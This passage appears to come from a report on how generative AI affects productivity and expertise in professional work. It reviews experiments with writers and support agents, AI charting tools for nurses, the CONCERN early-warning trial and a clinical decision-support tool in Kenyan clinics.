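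Public hospitals often charge no market price. Statisticians traditionally valued their output at what it cost to produce, so measured productivity could not grow. Under this method, a hospital that treats the same patients with fewer nursing hours appears to produce less. Some countries, including the United Kingdom, count treatments instead. This is an improvement, but a nurse who prevents an infection also prevents the treatment for it, so good nursing can reduce the count unless statisticians adjust for quality. In the United States, hospitals usually include nursing in the daily room charge, so it has no price of its own. The figures also combine everyone in the industry, from surgeons to cleaners. For these reasons, they could miss a real gain among nurses or paralegals, or show an apparent gain unrelated to AI.

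### An experiment with professional writing

Two studies did much to shape what economists expect from generative AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals on an online platform in January and February 2023. They were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers. Each did two writing tasks meant to take 20 to 30 minutes and drawn from their own occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email.

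Everyone did the first task without help from the researchers. Before the second, a random half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and were allowed to use it. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that signing up took both groups the same effort. Three experienced people from the same occupations graded each piece from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT, and writers earned a bonus for good grades. The graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.44 between their marks.

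The control group took an average of 27 minutes on the second task, and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes (40 per cent) less. Grades rose by 18 per cent, or 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the grades varied). If the writers had spent all the saved time writing more documents, they would have produced about two thirds more per hour. Noy and Zhang did not measure this, because each participant had only one document to write.

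The weakest writers gained most from ChatGPT. Those with low grades on the first task improved by one or two points on the second and also saved about ten minutes. Those with high grades saved as much time but did not improve, perhaps partly because they were already near the top of the scale. First grades predicted second grades less well in the ChatGPT group, where the correlation was 0.14, than in the control group, where it was 0.41.

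The way participants worked weakens this as evidence that tools complement workers. A third of the ChatGPT group reported submitting ChatGPT's first answer unchanged. Those who edited were typically active for only a few more minutes, and those who edited longer did not get better grades. The graders also marked some of ChatGPT's raw output, and the professionals who had used ChatGPT scored no higher than that output. The experiment therefore showed mainly that GPT-3.5 wrote better than the weaker participants, and it gave little sign that the professionals' training added anything to what the model produced.

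### A field study of customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 agents doing their ordinary jobs, giving technical support by chat to small American businesses. Most of the agents were in the Philippines. Their employer, a large software company, introduced an assistant based on GPT-3, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. It suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions. The developers had trained it on past chats labelled by outcome, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

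The company could train only a few agents at a time, so colleagues on the same team gained access in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each agent's change in performance after gaining access with the change over the same months among agents who did not yet have it. Their main measure was throughput, the number of customer problems an agent resolved per hour. It rose by 15 per cent, from about 2.0 to 2.3. A comparison that did not account for differences between individual agents would have put the gain at 24 per cent. Chats became shorter and agents handled more of them at once, while customer satisfaction and the share of problems they resolved barely changed.

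Agents in the lowest fifth for skill resolved 36 per cent more problems per hour. Those in the top fifth resolved no more than before, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Newcomers also learned faster. After two months with the assistant, they performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who had never had it. During software outages, agents who had used the assistant for several months kept some of the speed they had gained, although outages were rare and the estimates are imprecise.

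The main weakness is that managers chose who got access first. If they favoured agents who were about to improve anyway, the estimate is too high. The researchers checked this by using the date each agent's team first gained access, and found a larger effect. The company had also run a small randomised pilot. The researchers had no information on its control group, so they compared the pilot agents who got the assistant with all the agents who did not yet have it, and found similar effects.

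A later trial in the same line of work produced a much smaller gain in speed. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the online retailer Alibaba randomly gave about half of 5,940 newly hired agents an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. Those agents' chats became 1.1 per cent shorter and customers rated them slightly higher, but customers came back with the same problem within three days just as often as before. The ratings alone would have suggested that the service had improved, even though the assistant was solving no more problems. The effect may have been small partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. The chats were also fairly standard and lasted about eight minutes, compared with 40 at the software company.

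### Why the results do not carry over to licensed work

Noy and Zhang chose tasks that required neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular organisation. A paralegal's appeal needs both, because it has to give the claimant's medical history correctly and cite rules that exist. Checking the history and citations takes time that the experiment did not include. In a follow-up two weeks later, about a third of the participants not using ChatGPT at work said it was no use in their job, mostly because it had no information about their customers or products.

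The support agents did need facts, but they could send a reply without approval, and if it was wrong the customer could write back. A nurse who accepts wrong advice about a deteriorating patient may not be able to correct the mistake, and a paralegal's mistake about a deadline may be discovered only after the claim is lost. The AI assistant had also been trained on a large archive of chats with known results, whereas few hospitals or law firms can link each nursing decision or legal draft to what happened afterwards.

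Support agents also turn saved time into output almost automatically, because the next customer is already waiting. But nurses usually have the same patients for a whole shift, and paralegals may wait weeks for a medical record or a lawyer's signature.

Both studies compared stronger and weaker workers in the same job. Autor hopes AI will go further and let people in one occupation do tasks that belong to another. It is encouraging that a new support agent can catch up with an experienced one, but this does not show that a nurse with AI can make a doctor's decisions.

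### Whether weaker workers always gain most

An experiment in Argentina comes closer to Autor's question, because it compared people with different amounts of education. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults to diagnose a business problem from several documents and write a reply to their boss. A random half had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Among participants without it, people who had completed more than half of a university or other post-secondary course scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than those with less education, while among participants with it the gap was 0.14. The less educated group with AI also scored well above the more educated group without it.

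That is expertise-levelling on a single task, but Cruces and colleagues designed the task to need no specialist knowledge. They then took the assistant away and asked everyone about the cause of the problem. Among those who had used the assistant, the more educated were ahead again, by 0.20 standard deviations. The less educated in this group still did slightly better than less educated people who had never had the assistant, so they had kept some of the benefit.

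In other studies, stronger performers gained more from AI. Cruces and colleagues cite an experiment in Kenya in which already successful entrepreneurs profited from AI business advice while weaker ones lost money. Stronger students gained more in a university debating competition, and a study of more than 160,000 software developers found gains mainly among experienced developers. At Alibaba, weaker agents gained the most, but the best agents received lower ratings and had more customers return with the same problem. These top agents used the assistant less than others did, so blind trust in it is an unlikely explanation. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted how they switched between simultaneous chats.

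*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that AI helps most consistently with structured tasks, and that ambiguity affects the results more than complexity does. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (Merola, Ernst and colleagues, 2026), a brief for the International Labour Organization that draws on the same review, adds that AI tends to narrow gaps between workers in simple tasks and can widen them in work that depends on judgement.

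The results may be mixed because the gain depends on what the worker has to contribute. Workers whose own answer would have been worst gain most when the tool's answer is good enough to hand in. But if they must decide which suggestion suits the case, as the Kenyan entrepreneurs had to, those who know the case better have an advantage. A beginner could catch up with an experienced paralegal on a standard letter and still be much worse at noticing when the letter is wrong for the client. The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI narrows the gap between workers on well-defined tasks, but not that weaker workers gain most in general.

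### What happens to half an hour

If software saves each of 24 nurses 30 minutes in a 12-hour shift, the total saving is 12 hours, or one nurse's shift. In theory, 23 nurses could then do the work of 24.

In practice, each nurse might save six minutes on each of five patients, at different moments and partly while waiting for something else. The hospital can't combine these minutes into a shift and send one nurse home. Staffing rules may also prevent it. California, for example, requires at least one nurse for every five patients on general medical and surgical wards. If the 24 nurses already have five patients each, sending one home would give some of the others a sixth, which the rule forbids however quickly they do their charting.

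The hospital could use the time to treat more patients, but only if it has spare beds and its nurses are below their patient limit. Nurses might give better care by turning patients more often or explaining medicines properly, which would affect patients' outcomes but not the number treated. They might rest, take a meal break they would otherwise miss, or go home on time. Some of the half hour may go into checking what the software wrote, so that part isn't saved. Over time, the hospital might employ fewer staff by not replacing nurses who leave, or by redesigning shifts where the rules allow. A trial that records only charting time can't show which of these happened.

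Surveys of other workers suggest that much of the saved time does not become output. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025. Recent users of generative AI reported that it cut their working time by 3.8 per cent on average, which would be about 27 minutes in a 12-hour shift. Those who saved more time did not report producing more (the correlation was 0.008), and Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as leisure on the job.

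Workers estimated both figures in that correlation themselves. Errors in their estimates would hide a real link, so the survey cannot prove that output stayed flat. However, official records from Denmark also suggest that it did. According to Merola and colleagues, Danish workers reported saving about 3 per cent of their hours, but researchers could detect no change in earnings or recorded hours within two years of ChatGPT's launch.

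### Common problems with the trials

*The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) pooled early studies and estimated an average productivity gain of 17 per cent. That average combines different measures from different kinds of work, so it cannot replace the missing figure for nurses or paralegals. The paper also found some evidence of larger gains in experiments than in studies that did not assign the tool at random. Experimenters choose the participants and the tasks, and both choices can make a tool look more effective than it is.

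People who volunteer for a trial of AI are probably keener on it than their colleagues. Random assignment makes the groups with and without AI comparable with each other, but not with the nurses who did not volunteer. At Alibaba, where the company decided who got the assistant, 18 per cent of the agents with access never used it in four weeks. Researchers also recruit whoever is available, and some legal experiments have tested law students instead of paralegals.

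Short trials miss how behaviour changes with use. A nurse may respond to every warning in the first week and ignore most of them by the third month, or she may trust the software so much that she stops checking for herself. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of software that assists human decisions, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 of the trials dealt with such changes. Wang and Baiocchi recommend measuring three things separately: the effect when people first use a tool, how it changes as they get used to it, and how well they perform if they lose it. Researchers would randomly assign people to start and stop using the tool at different times, with some using it throughout and others never.

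Graders who see only the paperwork cannot assess what it leaves out. For example, a fluent nursing note may omit an important symptom, and a grader who never met the patient would not know. In a Nigerian study of health workers using AI, reviewers working from the records disagreed with physicians on site. Blind grading prevents favouritism towards one group but does not solve the problem of missing information.

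Control groups often have some exposure to AI. In early 2023, between 10 and 20 per cent of Noy and Zhang's control group used ChatGPT, which made the measured effect smaller than the true one. Office workers who never use a chatbot are much harder to find now. Exposure can also inflate the measured effect. In some trials, the same clinician sees the software's advice for some patients and not for others. If she has come to depend on it, she may do worse without it than she used to, and the software will look more useful than it is.

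By the time a study appears, its tool is usually out of date. The support assistant ran on a model from 2020, and the journal article came out in 2025. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) estimated the effect of a model's age by giving more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either no AI or one of 13 models of different ages. People finished their tasks about 8 per cent faster for each year newer the model was. Newer models also did better work on their own, but people using them did not hand in better work than people using older ones. Older studies may therefore understate how much time a current tool saves on drafting, while their results for the quality of assisted work may be less out of date. Merali's participants gained much less on tasks that involved several steps and other programs, but they had only a chatbot with limited access to tools, whereas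 current agents can carry out many of those steps.

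## Nurses' paperwork and patient monitoring

Charting takes up so much of a hospital nurse's shift that it looks like the easiest place for AI to save time. At the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, inpatient nurses spent about 144 minutes of a 12-hour shift in the electronic health record, according to the clinic's *New initiative streamlines electronic documentation to reduce burden on nursing staff*. AI tools have cut charting by roughly 5 to 20 minutes a shift in the studies so far, none of which was randomised. Another kind of tool checks nurses' charting for signs that they are worried about a patient. The evidence for it is much stronger and includes a large randomised trial in which fewer patients died.

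### How nurses chart

A doctor's note usually covers one visit and records what the patient complained of, what the doctor found and what should happen next. Nurses mostly fill in flowsheets, grids with a row for each measurement or observation and a column for each time. Some entries are numbers, such as a temperature or the millilitres of fluid a patient has drunk. Others are choices from a list, such as the condition of the skin around a wound. A nurse adds to each patient's flowsheet throughout the shift.

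Software that drafts a doctor's note can summarise the conversation in the room, but software that charts for a nurse has to put each fact in the right row with the right time and unit. The conversation may not include those facts, because much nursing work is hands-on and silent, as OR Manager's *Ambient AI reshapes nursing workflows and boosts patient interaction* (2025) points out. A nurse who empties 40 millilitres from a drain has no reason to say the amount aloud unless the software relies on speech to record it.

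The University of Wisconsin's description of the software in its current trial, and Abridge, a company that developed a product with nurses at the Mayo Clinic, describe much the same process:

1. The nurse records the encounter and says her findings aloud as she works.
2. Speech recognition turns the audio into text.
3. A language model picks out the facts that belong in the record and matches them to flowsheet rows.
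4. The software shows the nurse a draft of the entries.
5. She corrects the draft and files it.

The last step largely determines how much time the tool saves. It also depends on her memory, because software cannot transcribe a finding she forgot to mention. A tool in Singapore addresses this problem in a different document, the report a nursing supervisor writes after a safety incident. If the supervisor leaves out an essential element, the draft shows a gap for her to fill, according to *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)*.

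### What nurses have saved so far

The most careful measurements come from German care homes. In *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation*, Schwabe, Ferizaj and colleagues studied 52 registered nurses in 14 homes that introduced voize, a smartphone app that turns dictation into structured entries. Observers followed each nurse through a full morning shift and timed every documentation task. They did this again about eight weeks after the app arrived, with the 44 nurses still taking part. Documentation time fell from 54 to 39 minutes a shift. The adjusted estimate of the saving was 15 minutes (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 22).

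The nurses believed they had saved 31 minutes, twice what the observers recorded. They had also overestimated how long they spent charting before the app, which the observers put at 54 minutes, or about 11 per cent of an eight-hour shift. Schwabe and colleagues cite earlier estimates of around 30 per cent for care workers. Definitions of documentation vary, but there may be less time for tools to save than such estimates suggest.

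The study had no control group, and the lead author and the observers worked for the company that makes the app. The nurses rated their records as less complete and of lower quality than before. Those declines could be due to chance because the survey had so many questions, and nobody audited the records. If the nurses were writing shorter entries, that could explain both the time saved and the poorer records.

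Three hospitals run by Taipei Medical University in Taiwan used an LLM for another part of the job, writing the document that tells the next nurse about each patient. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. The hospital's software collects test results, scan reports, surgical records and other data, so nobody dictates anything. It sends each type of data to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, with instructions for that type, then assembles the replies into a draft for the nurse to revise and confirm.

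Computer logs showed that each document took about 63 seconds less than in the month before the change. For a nurse with five to seven patients, that comes to five to seven minutes a shift. The sample was large, at more than 100,000 documents a month, but the researchers had only one month of earlier data and no comparison hospital.

Nurses revised between 51 and 86 per cent of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month. The logs do not record why, so a corrected error counts the same as a change of wording. They also do not show whether nurses left the other drafts unchanged because the drafts were correct or because nobody had read them closely.

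The team did change the design because of one error found in testing, where the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that appeared nowhere in the patient's record. The team tightened the model's instructions and required nurses to check every draft, but still considered the risk unacceptable, so it stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded figures directly. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but hospitals can display recorded figures without an LLM. Ambient documentation can't use this fix when a nurse says a reading aloud and it isn't recorded anywhere else.

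Chen and colleagues estimate that the three hospitals saved between 474 and 981 hours a month. That seems too low, because they counted each patient once, although patients stayed nearly five days and needed several handovers. Multiplying the 63 seconds saved per document by the number of documents gives about 1,900 hours a month, equal to the working time of 12 full-time nurses in hospitals that employ roughly 1,850. The model cost about $6,400 over three months, or two cents a document, so even a small time saving is worth having. A shortage of nurses had reduced the hospitals' usable beds from 2,675 to 2,195 by May 2025. Reopening some of them would extend the nurses' reach, but the time saved would not reopen many, because it is small and spread in minutes across the whole staff.

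The largest claimed time saving for American hospital nurses comes from Bon Secours Mercy Health, a Cincinnati-based group. Brian Weirich, LeAnn Martin and Allison Corbin described its use of ambient documentation in a case study in the journal *Nurse Leader* in April 2026. HealthExec's *Ambient AI can win big for nursing* reports that nurses with an average of 4.5 patients saved 20.6 minutes over a 12-hour shift. The case study's higher figure, 36.3 minutes, is an extrapolation to the whole group that assumes other units can match the leading ones.

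The three authors were colleagues at the hospital group, and Weirich is now chief nursing officer at Microsoft, which sells ambient documentation software. They attribute the gap between units to leadership and adoption rather than to the product's limitations. But units also differ in their patients, and nurses in a fast unit may be checking their drafts less. The 20.6-minute figure is plausible and close to the German result. The 36.3-minute figure is a target that no hospital group has yet shown it can reach.

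Larger figures are mostly anecdotes. One nurse at Mercy, a separate hospital group in Missouri, said Microsoft's Dragon Copilot saved her about two hours of charting in a 12-hour shift, according to *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), from the American Hospital Association (AHA). That would be most of the total time Cleveland Clinic nurses spent in the record.

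Hospitals can also save time by asking nurses to record less. *Smarter Charting Enables More Patient Connections* reports that charting time at Sutter Health, a Californian group, has fallen by 18 per cent since it launched a programme to simplify documentation. The same reduction in the Cleveland Clinic's 144 minutes would save 26 minutes a shift. The 18 per cent figure is Sutter's own, but it suggests that researchers should compare AI with a shortened flowsheet as well as with the old one.

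A randomised trial at the University of Wisconsin should provide firmer evidence on hospital nurses. Its protocol, dated May 2026, calls for about 250 registered nurses and nursing assistants. The researchers randomly assign whole hospital units to start using ambient software in week 8, 11 or 14, and compare units that have started with those still waiting. Every unit will have the software by week 14, so the randomised comparison will cover only the first six weeks of use. The researchers will measure staff wellbeing and time spent on flowsheets. The registry entry, *Ambient AI for Reducing Nursing Staff Documentation Time*, lists the trial as still enrolling and gives no results.

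### The evidence from doctors, and what carries over

Outpatient doctors and advanced practice providers (mainly nurse practitioners and physician assistants) have used ambient documentation for longer, and researchers have tested it more rigorously with them. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* summarises an earlier Wisconsin trial, in which clinicians started using the software in random order. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* gives the results of the largest of the three studies, published in the medical journal *JAMA*, which compared users and non-users at five American centres. None of the three studies tested the software with registered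 nurses charting on a ward.

| Study | Who took part | Time saved | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA randomised trial | 238 physicians | 9.5 per cent less time on notes with one product, no clear change with the other | Signs of less burnout with both |
| Wisconsin randomised trial | 66 outpatient practitioners | About 22 minutes a day on notes | Less exhaustion, no loss of note quality |
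| Five-centre study, not randomised | Over 1,800 clinicians with the tool and 6,770 without | 16 minutes a day on documentation | 0.5 more visits a week per clinician |

These savings are modest partly because many clinicians seldom used the software. The UCLA physicians used it in about 30 per cent of visits. In the five-centre study, only 32 per cent of users used it in more than half of their visits, and they saved three times as much documentation time as the average user. The others might not have saved as much by using it more, since people tend to keep using a tool that suits their work.

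Each clinician who adopted the tool gained only half a visit a week, which brought in $167 a month. Providence (2026), a hospital group in the western United States, studied 1,547 physicians and advanced practice providers and found that they spent less time on notes but had no more appointments a day. In Singapore, observers timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians for *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026). Documentation fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, but the total time per patient did not change significantly. The clinicians spent more of the consultation looking at the patient.

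Reduced exhaustion seems the most likely of these benefits to extend to nurses, who also dislike paperwork. Seeing more patients is less likely, because a ward nurse who finishes her charting early cannot add an appointment.

Advanced practice providers may be a better guide to nurses than physicians are. At Jefferson Health in Philadelphia, they saved 2.5 times as much time a day as physicians, according to *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026). But a nurse practitioner in a clinic writes the same kind of note as a doctor, so the result is weak evidence about flowsheets.

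The UCLA physicians reported noticing clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", and such errors could matter more on a ward. In a doctor's note, the surrounding sentences may reveal a mistake, but a wrong number in a flowsheet looks like any other number, and a colleague may adjust a treatment because of it. Doctors' tools can also create work for nurses. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a study that linked AI scribes to longer notes, which nurses also have to read.

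### Reading a nurse's worry from her charting

Most hospital early-warning systems estimate a patient's risk from vital signs and laboratory results, which may change only when the patient is already in trouble. Nurses often notice earlier signs, such as a paler face, slight confusion or blood pressure that recovers slowly after they turn the patient in bed. A worried nurse tends to check the patient more often and write more comments than hospital policy requires. Colleagues rarely look at those comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*.

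Nurse researchers led by Sarah Rossetti and Kenrick Cato built an early-warning system from this behaviour. It is called CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses). For example, a ward might require vital signs every four hours, but one night a nurse takes a patient's three times in 90 minutes and adds a comment about his colour. If every reading is normal, a conventional system would not raise an alert, but CONCERN treats the extra checks and the comment as evidence that the nurse is worried. It also uses the time of day, how long the patient has been in hospital, and nurses' decisions about giving medicines.

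The model learned these patterns from 217,166 past hospital stays. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that combines many simple branching rules, with each new set correcting the errors of earlier ones. It uses the previous 24 hours of records to predict whether the patient will deteriorate in the next 24. Every hour it updates a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name. Nurses, doctors and other prescribers can see the icon and open it to find out what drove the score, but it does not interrupt them with an alarm.

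*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested the system in 74 units of four hospitals in the north-eastern United States between 2020 and 2022. Half the units, chosen at random, displayed the system's score, and the other half did not. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays and excluded patients in palliative care or with do-not-resuscitate orders. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in 2025.

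The risk of dying in hospital at any given time was 35.6 per cent lower in the units with CONCERN. In those units, 0.55 per cent of patients died, compared with 0.95 per cent in the others. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, calculates that the system prevented one death for every 250 patients. The average stay was 158 hours instead of 173. The paper reports this as an 11.2 per cent reduction, although its averages and adjusted ratio both imply about 9 per cent. Patients were also somewhat less likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 25 per cent more likely to have an unplanned move to intensive care. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not change significantly.

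The extra transfers to intensive care make sense if doctors were acting sooner, but they could also have lowered the death count. The analysis followed each patient only to the first serious event, so it did not count the deaths of patients who moved to intensive care and later died there. The extra transfers probably do not explain the result, though. The CONCERN units had about 133 fewer counted deaths than they would have had at the other units' rates, but only about 58 more transfers. A follow-up analysis listed on Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* page also found lower mortality with CONCERN among 1,013 patients who had an unplanned transfer to intensive care.

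The trial took place during the COVID-19 pandemic and in only two health systems. Rossetti and Cato co-wrote a later study, listed by Columbia University, that used data from 208 American hospitals to show that charting patterns predict deterioration elsewhere too, but it did not show that the tool saves lives there. The benefit also depends on a doctor being able to act on the score. Liu, reviewing the trial for the clinical newsletter JournalFeed, recommends that hospitals increase their intensive care capacity before adopting the tool.

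CONCERN clearly complements nurses. It makes a nurse's own judgement visible to the doctor, who may not have visited the patient for hours, whereas most tools that embed expertise would give the nurse some of the doctor's knowledge. The nurses gained influence over medical decisions, but not the authority to make them. The model depends on nurses observing patients closely, so better software does not make their skill less necessary. But the trial measured patient outcomes, and it did not show that nurses cared for more patients or earned more.

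Software has a more active role at RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, which connected the Deterioration Index, a risk score from the records company Epic, to its rapid response teams, which treat patients who suddenly get worse. When the score indicates a high risk, the software calls the team without waiting for a nurse. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports 18 per cent lower mortality, while Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, notes that the teams also received more calls. This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial, but it suggests that patients can benefit even when software takes over one of a nurse's decisions. A better outcome alone therefore does not show that a tool is amplifying nurses' expertise.

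Ambient documentation could also interfere with CONCERN. Extra entries are a sign of worry partly because they take effort. If nurses can chart by talking, they may make many more entries about patients who are doing well, and the model would have to be retrained on the new pattern. Nobody appears to have tested the two together. A hospital that introduces ambient charting should check whether CONCERN's warning scores remain accurate.

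### What nurses object to

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) collects nurses' complaints about AI for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. It opens with a fictional nurse, Susan, whose night shift combines real nurses' experiences. She encounters at least eight kinds of AI in 12 hours and spends much of her time correcting charting summaries and AI-generated orders. Because the report draws on focus groups, it shows what nurses object to but not how common those objections are.

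Nurses complain that hospitals expect them to catch the software's errors without telling them who is responsible for an error they miss. Their worry about accuracy is reasonable. *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, 2026) reports that paediatric nurses who reviewed 117 AI-generated summaries for children coming out of surgery found them clearer than the surgeons' own notes but questioned their accuracy and timeliness. Having a nurse check everything before it enters the record, the usual answer to this worry, protects patients only if she has time to check properly. In the German care homes, nurses spent about a minute and a half a shift reviewing entries with the app, barely more than before, perhaps because the entries were easy to verify or because the nurses were not verifying them.

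Ambient documentation tools require nurses to narrate their care aloud, which is a new demand. *Understanding nurse communication key to effective ambient AI use*, from AONL, an association of nurse leaders, reports that nurses at Mercy were often uncomfortable saying what they were doing, so Mercy trained them to name their tasks specifically. Supporters point out that patients then hear what the nurse is doing and what she has found, but some findings are awkward to announce in a shared room or in front of relatives. Nurses could type those entries instead, if the hospital allows it. Bon Secours Mercy Health made ambient documentation compulsory for every patient interaction, and its case study reports that adoption improved once managers made this clear and supported it with training. Nurses may have complied without coming to agree with the requirement.

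Nurses also fear surveillance. Software that records a patient's care also records the nurse's work. CONCERN infers a nurse's worry from timestamps, which a manager could also use to see how often she visits each room. If nurses expected managers to judge them this way, they might chart to look busy, which would make the timestamps a less reliable sign of worry. Hospitals can evaluate a tool without monitoring individual nurses. The Taiwanese researchers, for example, used logs that did not identify nurses.

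The hardest objection to answer is that hospitals will use the saved time to give each nurse more patients. Weirich and his colleagues write that savings on the scale of their projected 36.3 minutes make ambient documentation "economically actionable". Chen and colleagues note that the time their system saved would cut spending only if the hospitals reduced staffing or overtime. Neither the German nor the Taiwanese study tracked how many patients each nurse had, so they cannot show whether workloads rose. The small change in doctors' appointments is mildly reassuring, but doctors often have more control over their schedules than nurses do.

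Hospitals and nursing leaders mostly reply that nurses should help choose and design the tools. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, makes this case in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026). According to HealthLeaders, leaders at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago told a 2026 conference that involving nurses early produces better systems and fewer obstacles in daily work. Involvement probably helps with awkward narration and badly designed drafts, but only a staffing law or a union contract can stop a hospital from raising the number of patients per nurse a year later.

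## Diagnosis and treatment by nurses and other non-physicians using AI

Autor hopes that workers with some medical training will use AI to make decisions that now belong to doctors. Studies in Kenya and Nigeria have come closest to testing this, but they involved clinical officers and community health workers, not registered nurses. In Kenya, physicians rated officers' notes and treatment plans more highly when the officers had an LLM, but a randomised trial of 9,691 patients did not show that patients recovered any better. In Nigeria, health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of their patients after LLM feedback, yet physicians who examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. The results are clearer for ultrasound, where AI guidance enabled nurses who had never scanned a heart to take images that cardiologists could use.

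### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers treat patients of all ages, often with no senior colleague to ask. Its AI Consult software checks their work during the visit. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the process:

1. The officer fills in one part of the patient's record, such as the complaint, the tests or the diagnosis, and moves on to the next.
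2. The software sends everything entered so far, without the patient's name, to a general-purpose LLM. Its instructions include a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of what counts as a serious problem.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.
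5. The officer decides what to do, and may leave the record as it was even after a red alert.

Penda first considered running the check only when an officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case from Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold, but an alert from the tool flagged his fast heart rate and recommended checking his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The alert was useful because Njeri knew how to listen to a heart and what the sound meant, which is the kind of foundational training Autor has in mind. She finds about half of the tool's recommendations helpful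 and says the rest are seldom wrong.

An earlier version, which officers had to open by clicking a button, shows the risks. In Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which officers had used it. The model, GPT-4o, gave potentially harmful advice in 7.8 per cent of them, most often about medicines. In 67 of these 115 cases, officers included at least part of the harmful advice in their final notes. They changed their notes in 38 per cent of all the visits reviewed, so they seem to have been no more likely to reject harmful advice than good advice. Follow-up found no patients who had come to harm as a result. Physicians found safety concerns much more often in the officers' own first notes, in 37 per cent of visits.

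### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda introduced the automatic version in January 2025 and gave it to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without it. The tool uses GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI, which paid for the study and employed several of the co-authors.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used AI. They scored each visit from 1 to 5 on history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the main period, from March to mid-April 2025, officers with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis, 13 per cent fewer in treatment, 32 per cent fewer in history-taking and 10 per cent fewer in choosing tests.

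The results imply that raters found a treatment error in roughly 57 per cent of visits without the tool and 49 per cent of visits with it. The raters agreed only modestly about what counted as an error, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their disagreements should not have favoured either group, because the raters didn't know which group a visit came from.

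Management also contributed to the gains. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4 per cent, which could have been chance. Penda then appointed an enthusiastic officer at each clinic to coach colleagues, and showed officers how their responses to red alerts compared with everyone else's. The share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved fell from between 35 and 40 per cent to 20 per cent. It stayed at about 40 per cent among officers without access, whose notes the software checked without showing them the alerts.

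Among officers with the tool, the share of visits in which the first check of any part of the record produced a red alert also fell over time, from 45 to 35 per cent. The officers were probably learning both to practise better medicine and to type what would avoid alerts.

Penda called patients eight days after their visits. Of those who had seen an officer with AI, 3.8 per cent said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 38 per cent of patients answered.

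### The randomised trial

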